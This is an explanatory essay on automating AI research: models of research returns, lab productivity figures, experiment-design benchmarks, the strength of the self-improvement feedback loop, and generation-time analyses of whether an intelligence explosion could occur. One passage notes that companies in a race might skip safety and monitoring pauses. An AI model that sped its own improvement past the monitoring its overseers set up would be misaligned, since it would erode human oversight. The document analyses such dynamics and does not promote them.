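Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and finds them five times as fast for the same money. If people find about 10% of the remaining apples with each $1,000, the results are:

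| Budget | People alone | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 18% | 25% |
| $4,400 | 36% | 36% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

The robot's expenditure horizon is $4,400. Doubling its budget from $10,000 to $20,000 gains almost nothing, because it has already picked nearly every apple it can reach. Similarly, an agent may do a week's worth of human work on a problem, but running it again will not produce a second week's worth. The cheapest plan is to use the robot first and then switch to people, who keep progressing at the same percentage rate.

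This differs from the Jones model, in which a single number, A, describes the state of technology. An agent's prospects for improving a program can depend heavily on whether people or earlier agents did the previous work, even if the program is equally efficient either way. METR's agents were at a disadvantage because record 78 already included some improvements made by AI.

A more capable AI system can find improvements that were too hard for earlier ones, so each new generation should bring a jump in progress followed by a slowdown. Frequent releases would blur the jumps into a fairly smooth curve. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the feedback loop can sustain itself if each generation's discoveries increase the next generation's abilities by a larger amount each time. That requires many undiscovered improvements that are only slightly too hard for current systems to find. Nobody has measured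 how many there are, and Cunningham and Shetty present this part of the model only as a proof of concept. They also leave out the help that agents give human researchers, which may matter more at present than what agents do alone.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies can measure how much AI helps with their own projects, but outsiders can rarely check the results. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines of code and excludes most experimental scripts. Claude's share of the decisions about what the code should do may be very different.

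The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. The company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

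In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This measure of use, rather than output, suggests that its researchers find the models much more useful than before, but the share could still be small if it started near zero.

Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The comparison between models is good evidence for Premise 2, because the newer model did far better on the same task. The size of the speed-up is much weaker evidence, because, as Anthropic warns, it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting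 code leaves. Hundreds of hours of human work had already gone into the speedrun code, which is probably a large part of why the agents there gained only about 1%.

A third kind of evidence comes from research with a less fixed procedure. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using a weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

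### Choosing the next experiment

Most of these results involve a clear goal and a quick way to check progress. Researchers also need what they call taste, the ability to choose promising problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design and interpretation separately from coding. The model under test decided which experiments to run, and a second AI system wrote and ran the code for every participant.

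The eight new problems covered areas of AI development such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100. The 24 human experts had the same limits and coding system, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. A model scored 2 if it could match that baseline with half the computing time.

By this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.03, Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 and Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5, because results varied enormously between problems. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. Scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and have doubled about every three months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by a human expert.

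Recent models have become much quicker at reaching a given result, but the quality of their final results has improved more slowly. Measured against the expert's result, and ignoring how much computing each model used, that quality has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The researchers also checked 540 of the models' solutions for ideas absent from the published literature and found none. Most of the better solutions combined or modified known techniques. The human experts did not invent anything either, so the test may have been too short for invention. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

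Real research rarely comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. They did not test whether the models could choose problems worth solving.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments from its own research when a researcher working with Claude had chosen an unproductive direction. It asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025. But this sample consisted entirely of human mistakes. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only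 about 20% of the time.

These weaknesses matter less if AI advances mostly through small steps. Anthropic argues that it does, because ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, systems that never invented anything could do most of the research. Under the apple-picking model, however, such systems would collect the improvements within their reach and then depend on people for ideas like Muon, unless those improvements also gave them better judgement.

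### How strong the loop is now

To tell whether the loop can sustain acceleration, researchers need to know how much each improvement contributes to the next. Cunningham and colleagues break this question into three links:

1. How much does more research effort improve algorithmic efficiency?
2. How much does greater AI capability increase research effort?
3. How much does better algorithmic efficiency increase AI capability?

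Each of the three links in the loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in its output caused by a 1% change in its input. Research effort here includes human work, AI work and computing for experiments. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

The first elasticity is r, which they put at about 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests of AI models. Doubling training compute has typically raised a model's ECI by about 4.5 points. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

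With these values, the product exceeds 1 if the second elasticity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

One doubling of algorithmic efficiency shows where the threshold comes from. The next model gains about 4.5 points, and if each point raises research effort by roughly 15%, the effort doubles. With r equal to 1, twice the effort is just enough to make the next doubling of efficiency take no longer than the last.

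To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain averages about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency increases research effort by about half, less than the doubling required.

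The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and human labour is only one input to research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, since the survey asked about Mythos Preview but the 16-point difference is for Opus 4.8.

Other uncertainties could put the loop above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, which an average over 16 points would hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold. The value of r is just as important. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that it improves tenfold when every stage of development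 is counted. That figure would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so even 9% would exceed it.

Recent growth in AI labour pushes the estimate the other way. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it might have, then r is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of greater capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

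In the TasteVal results, efficiency in choosing experiments has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025, or about 16% per point. This looks like enough to cross the threshold, but the gain applies only to computing for experiments. If that computing made up half of a company's research spending, a 16% gain would increase total research effort by about 8%. Faster coding would add to this, perhaps enough to reach 15%. The calculation also assumes that results from eight tidy problems on a single chip carry over to the largest AI projects, and Jaffe and Sherburn give several reasons to doubt this.

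Even a loop above the threshold might speed up only some kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that make AI useful elsewhere. Only the narrow ability has to improve for the loop to continue. AI systems could therefore improve faster and faster at optimising AI while their other abilities advanced much more slowly, perhaps because those abilities depended on data the systems could not produce.

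### What AI researchers expect

Experts disagree about whether current methods will lead to automated research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems first become very good at programming and then gradually take over research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

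Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce plenty of both. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new breakthroughs. Interviewees suggested that people inside the companies see progress earlier and have watched past objections fail. They also suggested that the companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and that the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate it. The sample is not a reliable measure of how common each view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed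 to take part, and the interviews predate most of the results described above.

Numerical forecasts differ too. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about full automation rather than the pace of progress.

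## Training a researcher and copying one

The first of the two limits on human research is training time, meaning the time needed to produce an additional competent researcher. The next section covers the time needed to train a better model, which is a separate limit. A person's training takes up most of the first three decades of life, and each generation has to start again from nothing.

### The burden of knowledge

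The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones whose equation appears above) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) that this limit tightens as science advances. An owner can hand over a machine at once, but a student can absorb knowledge only at a limited rate. To stand on the shoulders of giants, "one must first climb up their backs", which takes longer as knowledge accumulates.

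In a companion paper, *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones reduces the problem to a short formula:

E = bD

Here D is the distance from knowing nothing to the frontier of a field, b is the breadth of the frontier a researcher can work on, and E is the time spent in training. If D grows by 50%, a new researcher could train 50% longer and keep the same breadth. She could also train for the same time and cover a third less, or train 20% longer and cover 20% less.

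More specialized researchers can do less alone, so they need larger teams. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, probably the only person in the world who knew how.

People also choose which field to enter. If one field demanded much more study for no more reward, fewer people would enter it. The model therefore predicts that the length of training evens out across fields at any one time, and that researchers in deeper fields have narrower expertise and work in larger teams.

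### Evidence from patents and prizes

Jones tested these predictions on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. He took an inventor's first patent as a sign that training had ended, and found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by matching names and zip codes to public records. To measure breadth, he counted how often inventors working alone switched technical fields between consecutive patents. For the companion paper, he studied 547 Nobel Prize winners and 286 inventors listed in histories of technology.

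| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | up 0.66 years per decade | 1985–1999 |
| Chance that a solo inventor switches field | down about 6% per decade | 1975–1993 |
| Average number of inventors per patent | from 1.73 to 2.33 | 1975–1999 |
| Age at great achievement | up about 6 years | 20th century |
| Age at which great innovators became active | from about 23 to 31 | 20th century |

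The inventors with known ages were not a random sample, but they show the same trends in team size and specialisation. Team size rose in all 36 technical categories, and field-switching fell in 34.

Fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and more specialised inventors, as the model predicts. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and amusement device patents 1.41. The average age at first patent was about 29 in almost every field. Some of this uniformity comes from the method, because Jones included only people who first patented between 25 and 35, and an average over that range tends to fall near 30. He got the same result with other age ranges, but any narrow range would hide some of the differences.

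The age at which innovators made their great achievements rose by about eight years, after adjusting for field and country of birth. Jones attributes roughly 40% of that rise to an ageing population and the rest to innovators starting later. He found no sign that they make up for the later start by staying productive longer.

The world wars provide a rough natural experiment. Future Nobel laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when either war began finished their doctorates about two years late, so they seem to have had to make up the training they missed. The Second World War also delayed their prize-winning work by two to three years, but the First World War had little such effect.

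Jones estimates that starting later reduced a great innovator's lifetime potential by about 30% over the century. A typical research worker's contribution to productivity growth fell by about 70% over the same period. He says the later start explains nearly half of that decline, but the effects multiply, so other causes must have reduced that contribution by about 57% on their own (0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.3).

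The burden of knowledge also affects estimates of the returns to research, r. Jones points out that it slows growth in much the same way as the fishing-out effect, so estimates of β from human research probably mix the two. Automated researchers who escaped the burden would have a lower β and a higher r than those estimated from human data. On his figures, the burden accounts for about 30% of the decline on a logarithmic scale. Removing it would raise the Bloom team's estimate of r for the whole US economy from 0.32 to about 0.45, which is still far below 1. Even that adjustment may be too large, because statistics on research workers often leave out students, and a later start does not by itself reduce the output of people who have already started.

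### Newer evidence

More recent data confirm that teams are growing, but the evidence about individuals is less clear. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled about 48,000 articles from six fields and found that team size grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022. Each paper also covered a slightly narrower range of topics.

The researchers themselves did not clearly become more specialised. Among established authors, the breadth of recent work rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1 between 2010–2014 and 2019–2022, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. A fall at the rate Jones found for inventors, 6% per decade, would have been about 0.036, well outside that interval. The two measures are not really comparable, since Jones's counts switches between patents and this one measures the spread of an author's topics. Still, the result suggests that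 teams can grow without their members becoming more specialised.

Researchers also disagree about whether specialising helps. Nee and colleagues found that authors with more previous work in a paper's subfield tended to get more citations for it, while breadth made no clear difference. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) studied whole careers, using 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. Scientists who moved across fields were more likely to keep producing innovative work, while those who stayed in narrow fields became less innovative with age. If changing fields is the cause, specialisation makes researchers less innovative over time, in addition to requiring larger teams. A researcher who did not have to specialise would then save time and also be more likely to stay innovative.

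The age at first patent is a doubtful guide to when training ends. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman's *Invention and the Life Course* (2021) found ages for about 1.2 million US inventors, whose rate of patenting peaked in their early 40s. Brandeis University's summary of the research, *The age of invention*, adds that 22% of first-time filers were over 50. Few of them can have been in training until then. Jones avoids this problem by leaving out late starters, and he found no upward trend in age among people who first patented after 35. His trend therefore applies only to people who become inventors early in their careers.

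*Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with a higher proportion of first-time authors produced more disruptive papers, meaning papers that later authors tend to cite instead of the work those papers built on. This result, which held for teams of every size, fits the model less well. A team may not need every member to know the whole field, but beginners usually work with experienced colleagues, so the result doesn't show that training is unnecessary.

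### Does more knowledge mean longer study?

A new theory can make much of the old learning unnecessary. Astronomers before Copernicus had to learn a system of circles upon circles that astronomers today don't need. If such replacements were common enough, knowledge could grow without lengthening anyone's education.

Physics in the early twentieth century is the best-measured example. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, worked out when 525 Nobel laureates did their prize-winning research. The share of physics laureates who had done it by the age of 30 peaked at 31% around 1923, while quantum mechanics was replacing older theories. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little about classical electromagnetism. At 23, he developed one of the first forms of quantum mechanics. Physics laureates of the period also finished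 their doctorates younger, and leading papers cited more recent work. (Part of the effect came from a shift towards theory, since theorists tend to make their discoveries about four years earlier than experimenters.)

The share of prize-winning physics done by people aged 40 or under peaked at 78% in about 1934 and had fallen to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable period dominated by young researchers. A revolution can shorten training in one field for a generation, but revolutions have been too rare to stop training from getting longer overall.

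Tools also reduce how much people have to learn. A programmer can use a laptop without knowing how to make a chip, and a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. This is probably why training time has grown much more slowly than knowledge. But tools kept improving throughout the period that Jones studied, and the age at which inventors started still rose. Anyone who wants to improve a tool also has to learn the details that its users can ignore, which is why Hoff and Mazor needed Faggin.

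AI may be an especially powerful tool of this kind. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, give as examples programs that turn papers into podcasts and write literature reviews on request. If AI helps people reach the frontier sooner, it will narrow the gap between human and automated researchers. Publication data show little sign of this yet. Nee and colleagues found no systematic break in their trends after 2022, and no clear difference between subfields where AI was already common and other subfields, but their data stop in 2025.

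The delay could also come from institutions. Funders may prefer established scientists, and universities may demand more qualifications because so many people apply. Jones considers whether longer training mainly builds the reputation needed to win grants. He replies that economists also do their prize-winning work later than they used to, although they rarely need large grants. His patent data are better evidence against this explanation. Age at first patent rose whether the patent belonged to a company, a government or another kind of owner, and companies do not have to follow the customs of academic funding. But companies hire people with doctorates, so universities could still cause part of the delay. Jones and Weinberg do not settle on a cause.

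The argument about AI does not depend on settling this, because it requires only that human training take many years, not that it keep getting longer. Great innovators already needed about 23 years in 1900. Better institutions might recover some of the time lost since then, but every new researcher would still need their own education.

### Paying for training once

The cost of training a model does not depend on how many copies the developer later runs. If a training run costs T and each copy costs c to run for a year, N copies cost T + cN in the first year, or T/N + c per copy. As N grows, T/N shrinks, and the cost per researcher becomes almost entirely the cost of the hardware to run it.

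If each new researcher takes 31 years from birth to become active, as Jones estimates for great innovators, 10,000 of them take 310,000 person-years. They can all learn at once, so a laboratory would wait about three decades, but another 10,000 would take another 310,000 person-years. An AI developer that already knows how to make a good enough model needs one training run, which takes a few months. It can then load the weights onto 10,000 machines, or 20,000 if it has them, without training the model again.

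The training run looks much less efficient if the developer wants only one researcher. The table uses Davidson and Houlden's figures of 10^28 operations for the training run and 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning.

| Number of researchers | Total for people | Total for one training run | Training per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^24 | 10^28 | 10^28 |
| 10,000 | 10^28 | 10^28 | 10^24 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^30 | 10^28 | 10^22 |

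On these figures, the two methods break even at 10,000 researchers. With a million, each copy accounts for only a hundredth as much learning as a person. Davidson and Houlden's range of uncertainty puts the break-even point anywhere from 100 to a million copies. The millions of researcher equivalents that Chan and colleagues think a leading developer could run would exceed even the top of that range. (Brains do this work on food, so the table compares amounts of learning and not bills.)

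After training, running costs determine how many copies a developer can afford. The Anthropic agents that studied how to supervise stronger models used about $18,000 of computing in 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 copies working around the clock would cost about $2 billion a year. A developer with $500 million a year could run only about 2,500, or 5,000 if the hourly cost halved, however cheap it was to copy the weights. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed, 10,000 people working 2,000 hours a year would cost $3 billion and work less than a quarter as many hours as the copies. Those agents could not do everything a researcher does, and more capable models may cost more to run.

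Copying also changes the burden of knowledge. If reaching the frontier takes 10% more study, each of 10,000 people has to do the extra work, while a developer only has to lengthen one training run. A model also doesn't have to give up breadth as people do. The same weights can hold knowledge of both computer architecture and chip design, so one copy could combine the expertise of Hoff, Mazor and Faggin if the training data contained it.

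### Knowledge that is hard to put into a model

That condition matters because copying a model reproduces what it knows without adding to it. A million copies of a model that cannot do a task still cannot do it. Copying therefore helps least when the hard part is getting the knowledge into even one model.

Some laboratory skills are never written down. An experienced chemist may be able to tell from the look of a mixture when to stop a reaction, and her students learn to do the same by watching her and making mistakes. A model trained on her published papers learns the recipe but may not learn this judgement. Developers could film experts or let robots practise, but practice with real materials can go no faster than the reactions themselves. Once one robot had learned the skill, its developer could copy it to every similar robot, whereas each human student has to learn it afresh. Some of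 the practice might still have to be repeated because laboratories differ. AI research has less of this problem because most of its experiments are programs, which leave detailed records.

Agrawal and colleagues think AI helps scientific work most when there are too many complex designs for people to search through but plenty of real or simulated data about them. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They expect tasks with little data to remain harder for AI, especially those that require judgement.

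Students often learn judgement from a mentor, who tells them which results to distrust and which problems to abandon. Published papers are a poor substitute because they mostly describe what worked. Agrawal and colleagues assume that good judgement across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for perhaps ten years. The TasteVal results have since weakened this assumption for designing experiments, but not for choosing problems.

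AI companies may be able to capture more of what mentors teach than a university could. They can keep records of their researchers' decisions, including unpublished failures, such as the 129 unproductive choices that Anthropic used to test its models. If a model learned good research taste from such records, every copy would have it, whereas a human mentor can train only a few students at a time, and some of them will not learn it.

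A field too new to have training data poses a different problem. In 1925, a physicist could not learn quantum mechanics from a textbook, and Heisenberg's ignorance of the old theory did him little harm. If a model had been trained on everything physicists had written by then, much of its knowledge would have been about the theory being replaced. Its copies could have tried more ideas than any group of people, but they would all have worked from the same few experimental results. Current models also seem to need far more examples than people do to learn a subject thoroughly. A model can read a few new papers while it works, but that may not give it the understanding a person gains from a year on the problem.

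It is also unclear whether a model's reading would make it more or less willing to abandon old ideas. Lin and colleagues found that scientists who moved between fields were less anchored to the literature they had trained in. A model has read across every field, so it might resemble those scientists, or it might stay attached to the accepted view in each field.

Copying an automated researcher saves the least time in a new field, where people have the least to learn. As the field matures, people need longer to reach its frontier, while the written record that can train a model grows. Automated researchers should therefore have their largest advantage in training time in old, well-documented fields.

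## How long each round of improvement takes

When an automated researcher finds a better training method, its own weights and those of its copies stay the same. The developer still has to train a successor with the new method and check that it works before the discovery can help with the next round of research.

This wait is a second kind of training time, separate from the years of education each human researcher needs. It is part of the generation time, which Ord defines as the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactors, where it means the average time between one birth, infection or fission and the next.

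### Slow loops and fast loops

Generation time depends on which part of an AI system changes.

| Change | Rough generation time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New way of making chips | years or decades | Engineers have to invent new machines and build factories |
| New base model | months | Training starts from scratch |
| Further training of an existing model | days to weeks | Training starts from weights that already work |
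| New software around a model | seconds to minutes | The weights stay the same |

Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, produces a base model. Developers then train it further, for example to follow instructions or reason through problems. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, and Altman expected to have a very strong model within a few weeks.

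The fastest loops are also the narrowest in scope. An agent could rewrite the software around its model many times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself never changes.

Faster research shortens only part of a round. If a round takes 180 days, with 90 for finding improvements, 60 for training and 30 for testing, even instant research would leave 90. (The experiments that come before a training run have limits of their own, which a later section covers.)

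Release dates are a poor guide to generation time because developers work on several models at once. A company that starts a new model every month and takes six months to finish each one can release one every month, but an improvement that goes into the model started in January cannot help design anything until July. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in late 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI had tested by mid-November 2026, but these dates do not show how long any of the models in between took. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training that rewards correct answers.

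### What growth to infinity requires

Feedback loops move in steps, but the Jones model treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped researchers find the next one. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, and a continuous model describes them well. It is less accurate when each round takes several months.

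The hyperbolic curve in the table of growth shapes starts at *A* = 2, grows at a rate of *A*²/4 per year and reaches infinity after two years. If the same gain is added only once a year, *A* goes from 2 to 3, then to 5.25, 12.1, 49 and about 650 after five years. This is still faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite at every date because a fixed generation time limits how many rounds can finish by then, and each round adds a finite amount.

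Growth to infinity therefore requires the rounds themselves to get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the *n*th round and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to *A*. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- **Zeno condition:** T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- **Boundlessness condition:** ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The Zeno condition is named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. It requires rounds to shrink fast enough that their total length is finite, and shrinking towards zero does not guarantee this. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the first thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, the first million take about 14.4, and the total grows without limit. If it takes 1/*n*² years instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months.

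If rounds shorten too slowly, *A* never becomes infinite, however large the gain per round. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^A. Starting from 1, *A* rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, but it always stays finite. In another example, the rounds shorten slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*^1.01 years and adding 1/*n* to *A*. The first million rounds raise *A* by only about 14, but *A* becomes infinite after about 101 years.

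Doubling time can be misleading. If yearly rounds multiply *A* by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. With one round a year it never reaches zero, though someone who tracked only that number might expect it to. The Jones model's infinite points when r is above 1 also depend on generation times shrinking fast enough.

The standard example of rounds that shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit in a finite time goes back to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do all the work of improving computers, and doubling computer speed makes the AI systems work twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings finish within four years.

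In Solomonoff's own model, the cost of computing halved every four years at first. Steady spending on machines gradually added artificial computer scientists to the human ones, which made the cost fall faster. His equations took from under five years to over 21 to reach infinity, depending on the spending. At $10 million a year, the figure he used for his forecast, they took about 11. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

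Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later found that the argument works even if computers do not speed up exponentially. It is enough for the *n*th generation to be *n*² times as fast as the first, though *n* times as fast is not enough. Both versions assume that a researcher who thinks twice as fast completes the whole round in half the time, but thinking faster does not shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory.

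### A minimum generation time

Suppose each round doubles capability, the first round takes 180 days, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of 30 days.

| Round | Capability at the end | Ends on day (30-day minimum) | Ends on day (no minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 4 | 270 | 270 |
| 3 | 8 | 315 | 315 |
| 4 | 16 | 345 | 337.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 375 | 348.8 |
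| 10 | 1,024 | 525 | 359.6 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 825 | 359.9997 |

If rounds had no minimum length, infinitely many would fit before day 360. With the minimum, capability doubles every 30 days from the fourth round onwards, so it grows about 4,600-fold a year. This is extremely fast, but the growth is exponential and does not lead to a singularity.

Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could follow a similar course. Progress would be exponential while people do the research, then speed up as AI systems take over and shorten the generation time. Once the generation time reached its minimum, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as capability approached a ceiling. He assumes that each round improves capability by the same percentage. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear. If the percentage kept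 rising, growth would stay faster than exponential but would still never become infinite in a finite time.

The process could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that AI systems could speed up progress tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, and people would then have to deal with a decade of advances every year.

Long rounds can also make it hard to notice that a loop has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop with a delay τ between an improvement and its effect on later research. Its reproduction number R, similar to the one for infections, measures how strongly each gain produces further gains after allowing for research getting harder. However much research effort a developer adds, the effect of an extra gain can at most multiply by R once per delay, a growth rate of ln R / τ. With the half-year delay Burtsev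 assumes, the effect takes at least six months to double if R is 2, and at least 3.6 years if R is 1.1.

Part of the minimum time for a round is a matter of choice. In August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold. A two-week pause adds about 8% to a round of 180 days but almost half to a round of 30. Safety work that takes a fixed time therefore causes a larger proportional delay as rounds get shorter, and companies in a race would be under more pressure to skip it.

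### The cost of retraining

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that having to retrain each better model, which might take months, would slow rapid acceleration but not stop it.

Davidson starts from a rough estimate that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Once training is included, halving the length of a round requires halving the training time as well as the research time. Developers normally use a gain in training efficiency to make a more capable model. But if training becomes twice as efficient, they could instead make an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips.

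The developer uses five doublings of software to speed up research and a sixth to shorten training. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings rather than five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger if acceleration would otherwise be extreme. For example, if a single doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

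Davidson's simulation gives a much longer delay. It begins just after AI systems have taken over AI research, with software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the compute goes to research and half to training the model continuously. After 60 days, training has become four times as efficient, but the model's total effective training has grown by only 60%, because the original run used the old methods.

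The table gives the number of months until software reaches infinity in the simulation, which Davidson uses only as a convenient end point.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A first run of 100 days makes the process a little over three times as long, and a run of 30 days makes it about twice as long. (The last row also assumes faster progress at the start.)

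The two analyses reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about the years before full automation. The 20% figure is based on AI systems taking over research gradually while developers shorten their training runs, so runs are already short when progress becomes very fast. In the simulation, automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. Davidson concludes that the whole process is unlikely to take less than ten months unless developers have already shortened their runs or can make large gains without retraining. His calculations leave out such gains, so they may overstate the delay. But the simulation allows one model to absorb improvements continuously, which is easier than starting again each time.

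The 20% figure also depends on how far developers can shorten a run. Training adjusts the weights one step at a time, because each adjustment depends on the last. Basing each adjustment on more examples lets more chips work at once, but Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* notes that beyond a certain number, extra examples bring diminishing returns. If a run needs 200,000 adjustments and each takes at least two seconds, the run takes at least 4.6 days, however many chips the developer has. Moving data between chips also causes delays. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the largest runs of the time were about 100 times smaller than the scale at which these delays would waste much of the chips' capacity.

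Training runs of a fixed size can become much shorter before they reach these limits. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's two-week training run would take under two hours on Colossus, a supercomputer built by xAI. Developers have mostly used faster computers to train larger models rather than to shorten training runs.

### How long training runs last

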